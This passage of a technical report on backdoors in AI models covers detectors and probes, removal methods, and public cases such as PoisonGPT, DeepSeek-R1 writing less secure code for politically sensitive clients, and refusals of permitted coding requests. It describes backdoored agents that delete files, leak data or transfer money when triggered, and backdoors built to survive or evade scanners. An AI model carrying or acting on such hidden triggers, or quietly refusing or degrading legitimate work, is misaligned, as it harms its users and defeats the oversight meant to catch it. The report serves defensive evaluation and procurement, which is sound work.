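The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters, which was also small compared with leading commercial models. The programme ended before open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and the only agents in its detection rounds moved through simple simulated worlds. Despite the perfect scores, the executive summary describes large language models as a security crisis and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. "Obsolete" seems too strong for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply,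 but TrojAI offers little evidence that detection works on subtler ones.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can have a weakness much like a backdoor even if nobody planted one. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass may then make it misclassify a picture of something else. TrojAI researchers call these accidental weaknesses natural trojans. Trigger inversion can find them as readily as it finds planted backdoors, because it searches for any small change that reliably produces a wrong answer.

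False alarms of this kind were a major problem throughout the programme. An attacker designs an adversarial patch after training to exploit a model's existing weaknesses. In object detection, such a patch could fool clean models more than half the time, while the triggers that the Purdue-led team reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The team therefore couldn't tell clean models from backdoored ones by attack success rate alone, and also had to look at the model's confidence in each object.

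Another method from the same team, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face classifier tells two people apart only by their noses. Swapping the neuron activity that represents the nose would make the model identify each person as the other. If a suspected trigger works through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural, because it only exploits a difference the model needs to tell the two people apart. Otherwise, the trigger remains suspect. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2 to 41 percentage points.

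TrojAI's evaluators reduced false alarms by making their models accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. Models on the market may not meet the same standard, so a detector could raise more false alarms on them than it did in the programme. Such an alarm may still be useful, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it too, but it doesn't justify accusing the supplier of sabotage.

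### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. Like SRI's method, it exploits memorisation. It first has the suspect model generate a lot of text, some of which may repeat poisoned training examples. It then tries each recurring fragment as a trigger and ranks the fragments by how they change the model's next-word probabilities and its attention pattern, which is how strongly the model draws on each word when it processes the others. A TrojAI team had earlier found that triggers in backdoored BERT models attract an abnormal share of attention whatever the surrounding text.

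According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the test went somewhat beyond TrojAI's range. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that flags 5 per cent of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of 13.

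Later work by others has been less favourable. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger-reconstruction scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour affected whole tasks and had no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each contained pieces of the biased content. This is a gap in coverage more than a malfunction, because there was no phrase to find. Of four other models with explicit triggers, the scanner seems to have detected only two. On one publicly released backdoored model, it ranked the true trigger first but extracted it in only 288 of 510 configurations.

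*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the assumption that poisoned examples will appear in a model's output when it writes freely. Its test model had a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 short passages that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that passage wouldn't have activated it. The test covered a single model and only the first step of the scanner's procedure, but it fits the result for models without trigger phrases. A scanner that depends on memorised wording has little to detect when the trigger is a tone or a topic.

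### Probes that monitor a running model

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers while it processes an input. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as descriptions of harmful and harmless conduct, and record how the activations differ. This difference gives a direction, w. For a new input with activations h, the probe computes

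score = w · h

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

Such probes detected when models built like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with a reported AUC above 0.99. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this worked even with general contrasting pairs that contained nothing about the trigger, so the tester doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

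A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for scanning it on delivery. It reacts when the trigger is present, so ordinary test inputs won't reveal a dormant backdoor, but during operation it might stop an agent before a harmful action. This requires access to the model's activations, so in practice the agency would have to run an open-weight model itself or persuade the provider to install the probe. With a million requests a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, staff would also have 1,000 false alarms to check daily. It's uncertain how well the results carry over to a real attack, because researchers planted the backdoors in these models themselves.

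### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

All these detectors depend on the backdoor leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a supplier can sometimes avoid leaving one that any practical test could find. Their definition compares a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester with a realistic amount of computing power,

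|P(tester says "backdoored" | backdoored model) − P(tester says "backdoored" | clean model)| ≈ 0

The difference between the tester's detection rate and its false-alarm rate must be negligible in the cryptographic sense, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. The tester then does practically no better than guessing.

The first result concerns a tester who can query the model but can't look inside it. The supplier can take any classifier and add a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the tester can't find a triggering input without forging one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. A buyer who has the weights might still notice the added check.

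The second result covers a tester with full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. It applies to a narrower group of models, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. The supplier uses the prescribed training method and data but secretly chooses these numbers so that they contain a backdoor. The tester can't distinguish them from ordinary random numbers without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

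The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors in classifiers exist. Their conclusion that detection is impossible means that no detector can catch every backdoor, but many remain detectable, as TrojAI's scores demonstrate. The stronger result doesn't cover today's language models, whose layers all change during training, but this doesn't mean they are safe. Both results require the attacker to control how the model is built, as the dishonest supplier does in case (c). An outsider who plants documents on the web has no such control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes the position stated in its title.

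The proof also leaves room for defences that don't need detection. If the buyer or a trusted third party provided the random numbers, the supplier couldn't use the second construction. Goldwasser and three co-authors published a paper in 2025 on removing backdoors without first detecting them.

### What it means when a scanner flags a model

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. These are hypothetical figures, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

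P(backdoor | flag) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. An agency that rejected every flagged model would turn away about 55 sound models for each bad one.

A clean result is more informative, but it doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Ten backdoored models remain among the 94,915 that pass, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor the detector can find. If a supplier has tuned its backdoor to get past this detector, the buyer learns almost nothing from a pass.

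The meaning of a flag depends heavily on the starting probability. If the agency already has reason to think that a supplier is 10 per cent likely to have planted a backdoor, the same flag raises that probability to about 67 per cent. Scanning models from doubtful sources closely may therefore make more sense than treating every flag in a large repository as a real backdoor.

A second detector could help too. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 24 per cent of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in another.

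Lowering the rate of false alarms would help more. For half the flagged models to have a backdoor, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of clean models. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is that low, testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's test used 13.

A warning that a model may contain a backdoor is much more useful if it includes a reconstructed trigger. The agency can try the trigger on new inputs, measure how often it works and compare the result with other models of the same type. If the trigger works reliably only on this model, the agency has good reason not to deploy the model, even if it can't tell whether anyone planted the weakness.

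## Removing a backdoor once it is suspected

An agency that suspects a backdoor in a model can replace the model, filter its inputs or try to repair it. If the backdoor is in the chat template or in code shipped with the model, the agency can replace that file and keep the weights. If somebody altered the weights after publication, as in case (a), the agency can download the developer's original and verify it. In cases (b) and (c), no clean version exists. An agency that uses a hosted service can't change the weights, so it can only filter inputs or switch to another model.

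Switching to another model is certain to remove the backdoor only if the new model has a separate origin. Two vendors may have fine-tuned the same base model, in which case both products could contain its backdoor.

### Filtering inputs

A filter can reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a method from the contractor Peraton that first runs the model on many slightly altered clean inputs and records how its outputs vary. If a new input produces a very different pattern, the filter rejects it. The method is more accurate when its designers can guess the kind of trigger, but a buyer often can't.

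Defenders can also try to filter out only the trigger and let the rest of the input through. One TrojAI team blurred images, because many visual triggers consist of fine detail that blurring removes. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for a trigger such as a date, a topic or the length of a conversation.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can remove the neurons that respond to it. Those neurons may also contribute to the model's normal behavior, so defenders often fine-tune the model afterwards to repair the damage.

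In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the suspect model's answers to clean inputs. Clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so the new model has little opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, called distillation into a smaller model "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Distillation may not remove every trigger. If the trigger is an everyday phrase that occurs in the supposedly clean inputs, the new model could learn the backdoor too.

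### How TrojAI scored repairs

A repair that destroys the backdoor is of little use if it also destroys the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For models without a backdoor, the evaluators set the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowered the score.

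The table shows Reese and colleagues' results for the 2024 round on image classifiers.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning weakened the backdoors but seriously damaged clean models. Most flagged models may be false alarms, in which case an agency that pruned all of them would mostly be damaging clean models. If half the test models were clean, a method that did nothing would have scored 0.5, only slightly below the score of 0.52.

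The other two methods came from SRI International. Both use an additional network that compares the model's activations on a new image with its activations on 300 reference images. One method rejects images that seem to contain a trigger, and the other changes the activations to produce the right answer. (The final report gives the second method's fidelity as 0.97 in its table but 0.94 in its text.) Neither method removes the backdoor from the weights, so the additional network has to check every input for as long as the model is in use.

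SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, far more than most buyers could collect. The reference images also need to be trustworthy. In a separate test of the second version, replacing five of the 300 reference images with poisoned ones raised the remaining attack success rate from about 18 to 26 per cent.

### Selective Amnesia and ETF-FT

Reese and colleagues single out two weight-changing methods as promising. They say both did well on fidelity, but the results table for the image round includes neither.

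*Selective Amnesia* (2022) removes a backdoor by making the model forget nearly everything and then retraining it on its original task. For a traffic-sign classifier, the defender first trains the model on clean images with random labels, which erases both its ability to classify signs and the backdoor. The defender then trains it on a small set of correctly labelled images. This restores its ability to classify signs but not the backdoor, because the images don't contain the trigger.

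The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need clean data. On three standard image datasets, the method used a number of images equal to 0.1 per cent of the original training set for the forgetting stage and 10 per cent for the recovery. On models from the TrojAI competition, it needed only 0.1 per cent for the recovery and completely suppressed the backdoors. These amounts may not be enough for a general-purpose language model, which has much more to relearn than a classifier. Almost no agency could obtain 10 per cent of a commercial model's pretraining data.

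ETF-FT relies on a geometric pattern in the last layer of a well-trained classifier. That layer has one list of weights for each class, which can be pictured as an arrow. As training continues, the arrows tend towards equal length and spread as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two arrows approaches

cos(angle) = −1 / (K − 1)

With three classes, the arrows point 120 degrees apart. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). A backdoor disturbs the symmetry because it sends inputs from every class to one target. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the arrows' lengths varied in classifiers with 100 classes. The standard deviation was 0.9 per cent of the average length in a clean model, 1.7 per cent when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, and 5.3 per cent when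 5 per cent was poisoned.

Gu and colleagues' method replaces the last layer with a randomly oriented, perfectly symmetrical one and freezes it. The defender then fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean dataset, which needn't come from the original training data. They tested the method only on image classifiers and left language models to future work. An exactly symmetrical arrangement of K classes needs at least K − 1 dimensions. A language model treats each token as a class and typically has many more tokens than its last layer has dimensions, so the method would have to change.

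### The language-model round

TrojAI's removal round for language models was much harder than its image round. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes 21 hidden test models, built from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The teams had two example models to practise on, one clean and one backdoored, while the image round had 288 training models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Their software had one hour of computing time per test model and no access to triggered examples.

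The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66 per cent. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43 (9/21). An entry called "trojai-example", which left the attack success rate at 76 per cent, scored 0.45. One team cut the rate to about 41 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on MMLU, equivalent to random guessing on a test with four options per question.

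More computing time might have produced better repairs. But Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem in general, because current methods can't guarantee that no part of a backdoor remains.

### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing the weights more directly, but also assumes the trigger is known. Training against a guessed trigger can backfire, since adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* may have taught models to recognise the real trigger better.

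Several researchers have therefore tried installing a backdoor with a known trigger and training it away, in the hope that the unknown one goes too. This might work because, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found, backdoors planted for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model even if their triggers differ.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed test on agents. The researchers, from ServiceNow Research, the Quebec AI institute Mila and several universities, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it as an agent with tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the resulting actions included deleting files, sending data to outsiders and transferring money.

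The simulated defender knew neither the original backdoor's trigger nor its action. It fine-tuned the model to have a second backdoor, then trained it to remove that backdoor, using examples in which the second trigger appeared but the agent behaved normally. Huang and colleagues describe the second backdoor as harmless, but in the experiments they chose its action from the same list of harmful actions.

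They ran the first step 115 times. The defensive backdoor failed to install in 15 runs, which a real defender would notice and could try again. In the other 100, the original backdoor had the following outcomes:

- It was gone in 56.
- It still worked at least half the time in 15.
- It worked less often in 10.
- In 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but rarely or never carried out the original action.

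In eight of those last 19 runs, the original trigger now set off the defender's action at least half the time. This also happened in some of the 56 apparent successes, so 56 per cent slightly overstates the success rate. A defender should choose a harmless action and keep the model out of service until the second step is complete.

Huang and colleagues report 40 runs of the second step, 35 of which ended with the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5 per cent. Training the agent simply to continue the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action worked in 14 of 18. The first step had already weakened or removed the original backdoor in many of these runs, so 35 out of 40 overstates the effect of the second step alone.

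Installing two to four original backdoors together made them harder to remove. The first step erased 28 of 78, or about 36 per cent. Training away the defensive backdoor then removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, a defender who knew one of the original triggers trained that backdoor away directly, which also removed 52 of 60 others. One of the eight that remained, a backdoor that transferred money, still worked every time.

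The researchers also examined one repaired model with a tool that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to produce. When the original trigger appeared, the model behaved normally, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in its middle layers. The repair had changed the model's response to the trigger without erasing all recognition of it. Nobody has tested whether later fine-tuning could reconnect that recognition to the harmful action.

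### How far the result carries over

The experiments covered one model and one set of simulated tools. The same team planted both the original and defensive backdoors, using similar fine-tuning data for both. This could have made the two backdoors more alike inside the model, and so easier to remove together, than if a real attacker had planted one and a defender the other. The study doesn't cover backdoors introduced during pretraining.

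The first step always removed the original action when both triggers were of the same type, for example two languages. This encouraging result may come partly from the experimental design. To measure recognition, the researchers had trained the model to announce each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think the defensive backdoor may have taken over the link between that phrase and the action. A real attacker would have no reason to train a model to announce its trigger.

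The study also didn't include a supplier who expected this defence. Zhan and colleagues' hardened backdoors, which kept an attack success rate of up to 76 per cent after ordinary training, are an obvious next test. Suppliers may also be able to make removal harder with little effort. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again with training examples written by a different model. All five still worked perfectly at first, but the first step now erased four. A dishonest supplier could try several sets of examples and deliver the version that is hardest to remove.

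Repair can also damage the agent. The second step reduced ordinary task success by about four percentage points when the agent learned simply to continue with its task. But in a separate test of seven backdoors, two cut ordinary task success to 4 per cent or less when each was installed at the study's usual learning rate. An agency would at least see this kind of failure in a normal performance test.

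### Checking whether the repair worked

The researchers could measure whether the original backdoor had been removed because they knew its trigger. A real defender could only confirm the removal of its own defensive backdoor, which would have been misleading in five of the 40 runs. The defensive backdoor's attack success rate fell to 2 per cent or less in all 40 runs, but in those five the original still worked at least 5 per cent of the time.

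If a scanner has reconstructed a trigger, the agency can try it on the repaired model. If the trigger never activates the backdoor in 100 independent tests, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that it now works less than about 3 per cent of the time. The tester also has to recognise variations of the bad behaviour, because a check for one exact sentence would miss a slightly reworded version and the backdoor would wrongly appear to be gone. These tests do not check for a second backdoor with a different trigger.

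Without a trigger to test, the agency can check the repair only by running its scanner again. If the scanner no longer flags the model, the repair may have removed the backdoor or only the traces that the scanner looks for.

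## Cases found outside the laboratory

As of early October 2026, no public report confirms that a model in government use contained a backdoor planted during training. The incidents people cite as evidence of the threat are researchers' demonstrations, malware in model files, interference with training, and unexplained suspicious behaviour.

### Demonstrations by researchers

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security published a tampered model to show how easily one could spread. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe how they edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave false information about the first moon landing, crediting it to a Soviet cosmonaut, but otherwise worked as before. They posted it on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. According to a press report in the AI Incident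 Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the disinformation. A 2025 summary by the security vendor Barracuda, also titled *PoisonGPT*, puts the difference in benchmark accuracy between the tampered and original models at 0.1 per cent.

PoisonGPT is an example of case (a), in which a sound original exists. A checksum from the real EleutherAI would have exposed the change. But someone fooled by the name would probably have taken the checksum from the impostor's page, where it would have matched. Anyone who asked about the moon landing could have found the false answer, so PoisonGPT is closer to planted propaganda than to a backdoor with a secret trigger.

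Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tampered with an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reported in July 2026 that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Ten is far below the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, but the article doesn't give an attack success rate or identify the trigger. If the model wrote unsafe code all the time, an ordinary code review would have a good chance of catching it.

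The trigger is clearer in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE. A researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models with different architectures to insert potentially malicious code whenever they edited part of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of their kernel edits contained the code, but the models behaved normally on every other task that the researcher tried. An agency that used such a model only for office software might never activate the backdoor, but a team using it to maintain the agency's servers could activate it on the first day.

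These people did not attack anyone. Their work shows that tampering takes few resources for someone with the right skills, but it does not show how often real attacks happen.

### Malware in model files

Attackers upload malicious files to model repositories. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported that about 100 models on Hugging Face carried malicious code. One of them, when loaded, opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a larger JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or at most about one in 2,500.

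A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two files on Hugging Face that used a trick it named nullifAI. Whoever made them had compressed them in an unusual way and deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. Python ran the malicious instructions at the start of each file before it reached the error, but Hugging Face's scanner flagged neither file. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than a working attack. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the company's report.

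Security companies also use the word "backdoor" for malware that gives an outsider access to a computer. The figure of 400 refers to malicious code, not to models with learned backdoors. Malware is easier to confirm than a learned backdoor because an analyst can read the instructions in the file and see which computer it contacts.

### Interference with training

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company said that reports of damage to more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated, and that its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern was apparently trying to disrupt the work of a colleague or team, and nothing public suggests that the intern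 planted a backdoor trigger. Still, the case is the best public evidence that an insider with ordinary access can tamper with training at a large developer. An insider planting a backdoor would try to avoid causing failed training runs, because they attract attention.

The pro-Russian Pravda network works from outside the AI companies, seeding the web with slanted articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of test answers. Later that year, researchers in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5 per cent. They attributed the chatbots' references to Pravda sites mainly to a lack of better sources on the subjects tested. Some answers in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them through a web search.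 Neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights.

### Sensitive words and insecure code

The case most like a real backdoor concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

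CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as web development and cryptography. The tasks stayed the same, but the instructions named different clients, such as a financial institution or a government organisation, and different places or groups, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. There were 121 combinations, and CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app couldn't have affected the results.

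When no client or place was mentioned, 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points.

Each combination had 250 responses, so 27.2 per cent would be 68 responses, compared with about 48 at the baseline. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a rise this large in one or two of 120 comparisons, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and says that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. The scoring model's errors could explain the pattern only if they were more frequent on code for sensitive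 clients.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that the refusal comes from the model's weights, because there was no outside filter.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish why the code got worse, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations could have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject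 makes a model behave badly on others.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. Planted backdoors in experiments often work more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas 27.2 per cent of the code written for the Tibetan client had a serious flaw. But a careful saboteur might want a small increase because it would be hard to prove. An agency that compared code written with and without the sensitive words in the prompt would need about 410 responses of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent. DeepSeek's training records might show whether the effect was intended, but CrowdStrike had only the finished model.

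An agency can decide whether to use the model without knowing the cause, because insecure code is just as dangerous when it is unintentional.

### The US government as a possible trigger

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports tests the consulting firm ran in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Telling Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder that it was writing code for the US government raised its vulnerability score by 130 per cent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20 per cent or less, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

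Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It also says the models inserted no backdoors into the code they wrote. This leaves open whether Qwen3-Coder itself has a backdoor that reacts to mentions of the US government. The Chinese models differed from one another, which counts against any explanation based only on their country of origin.

The evidence is thinner than the headline figure of more than 2,800 trials suggests. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Those scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and up to 27 client descriptions, so the percentages for individual models could be quite imprecise.

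The appendix is also inconsistent on refusals. It says that every Chinese model always refused to help US agencies with tasks directed against China but accepted the same tasks directed against Russia. Yet its own chart shows refusal rates on China-related tasks ranging from 8 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80 per cent for MiniMax M2.5, according to the breakdown by model in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Help Net Security also points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the problem, and an independent repeat of the Qwen3-Coder test would be more useful than another analysis of these figures.

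### What the government's own evaluators found

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. With a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

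These are serious weaknesses, but they aren't backdoors, and not every Chinese model is so easily hijacked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best of 31 publicly known attacks never hijacked that model, although CAISI's automated search for new attacks had some success.

Some behaviour depends on a condition that a tester could overlook. In November 2025 NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement.

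None of the results CAISI lists for DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 comes from a search for backdoors, so the lack of reported backdoors isn't evidence that these models have none. CAISI had the access to GLM-5.2 that a backdoor scanner needs, because it downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only how well Kimi K3 can attack computer systems.

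### Rare, or rarely found

The lack of a confirmed case could mean that backdoors are rare or that people seldom find them. How much it shows depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose governments use K backdoored models, and each has an independent chance d of somebody finding the backdoor and confirming it in public. Then

P(no confirmed case) = (1 − d)^K

If each backdoored model had a 50 per cent chance of being detected and confirmed, five of them would have only a 3 per cent chance of producing no confirmed case, so the lack of confirmed cases so far would be strong evidence that very few exist. If the chance were 1 per cent, even 100 backdoored models would produce no confirmed case about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance, but it is probably low, because few agencies appear to run detectors, and detectors are weak on large language models.

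There are still good reasons to think backdoors are rare. Attackers have simpler options, such as stolen passwords, ordinary malware and prompt injection. A backdoor works only if the target chooses the tampered model, the hidden behaviour survives any further training, and the trigger appears in the model's input. The people who uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face evidently preferred a method that works as soon as someone opens the file. TrojAI's scans of public repositories also found no coordinated attack, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited expired domains in the two datasets they checked.

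But those searches covered only some methods of attack, and a successful backdoor may leave nothing that looks like an incident. A security hole in generated code resembles an ordinary mistake, and a leak through an agent may look like the result of a stolen password. An intelligence agency that found a backdoor in a model on a classified network might well keep the discovery secret, and a supplier would have commercial reasons to do the same.

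The record is most reassuring about crude backdoors in popular open-weight models, which many outsiders can test. It provides very little evidence about backdoors that a capable supplier aims at one agency, since these might never activate for anyone else. The potential reward for planting a backdoor also grows as governments give AI agents access to files and credentials, so the record is a poor guide to the risk over the next few years.

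An agency is more likely to discover an attack later if it keeps the exact model files it used, along with records of prompts and outputs, because it can search them when somebody publishes a new trigger or a better detector. With a hosted service, the agency may have no copy to re-examine, because the provider can replace the model at any time.

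## How NIST SP 800-161 manages supply chain risk

An agency that can neither rule out a backdoor nor be sure of removing one still has to decide which models to accept, what to require from suppliers and how much access to give a model. SP 800-161 provides a method for making such decisions about any technology an organisation buys, but it contains no test for backdoors. Boyens and colleagues advise organisations to manage risk rather than try to eliminate it, because they cannot achieve much without taking some risk.

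### Origins and current version

NIST published the first SP 800-161 in April 2015, when federal agencies were worried about malicious, counterfeit or badly made information technology. In the broader 2022 revision, Boyens and colleagues dropped the term "ICT supply chain" (information and communications technology) because cybersecurity risks can arise in the supply chain of any product or service. One of their examples is a retail chain that suffers a data breach through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

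The revision also added advice on purchasing. Jon Boyens, who leads this work at NIST, said the SECURE Technology Act of 2018 played a significant part in that decision (Friedman, *NIST’s Boyens*, 2021).

The current version is the May 2022 revision, corrected in November 2024. According to NIST, the corrections clarify the advice on vulnerability reports and on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. Friedman (2024) noted in *NIST updates software supply chain guidance required under Biden cyber executive order* that the corrections also update the section on suppliers' statements that they develop software securely, to reflect a later White House memorandum. NIST's project news page, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, lists two new companion guides from the summer of 2026 but no Revision 2.

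### Whom it binds

SP 800-161 is a guideline and doesn't by itself have the force of a regulation. NIST wrote it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes NIST responsible for security standards and guidelines for federal systems. In Circular A-130, its policy on federal information, the White House budget office says it expects agencies to follow those guidelines, although they have some freedom in how they apply them.

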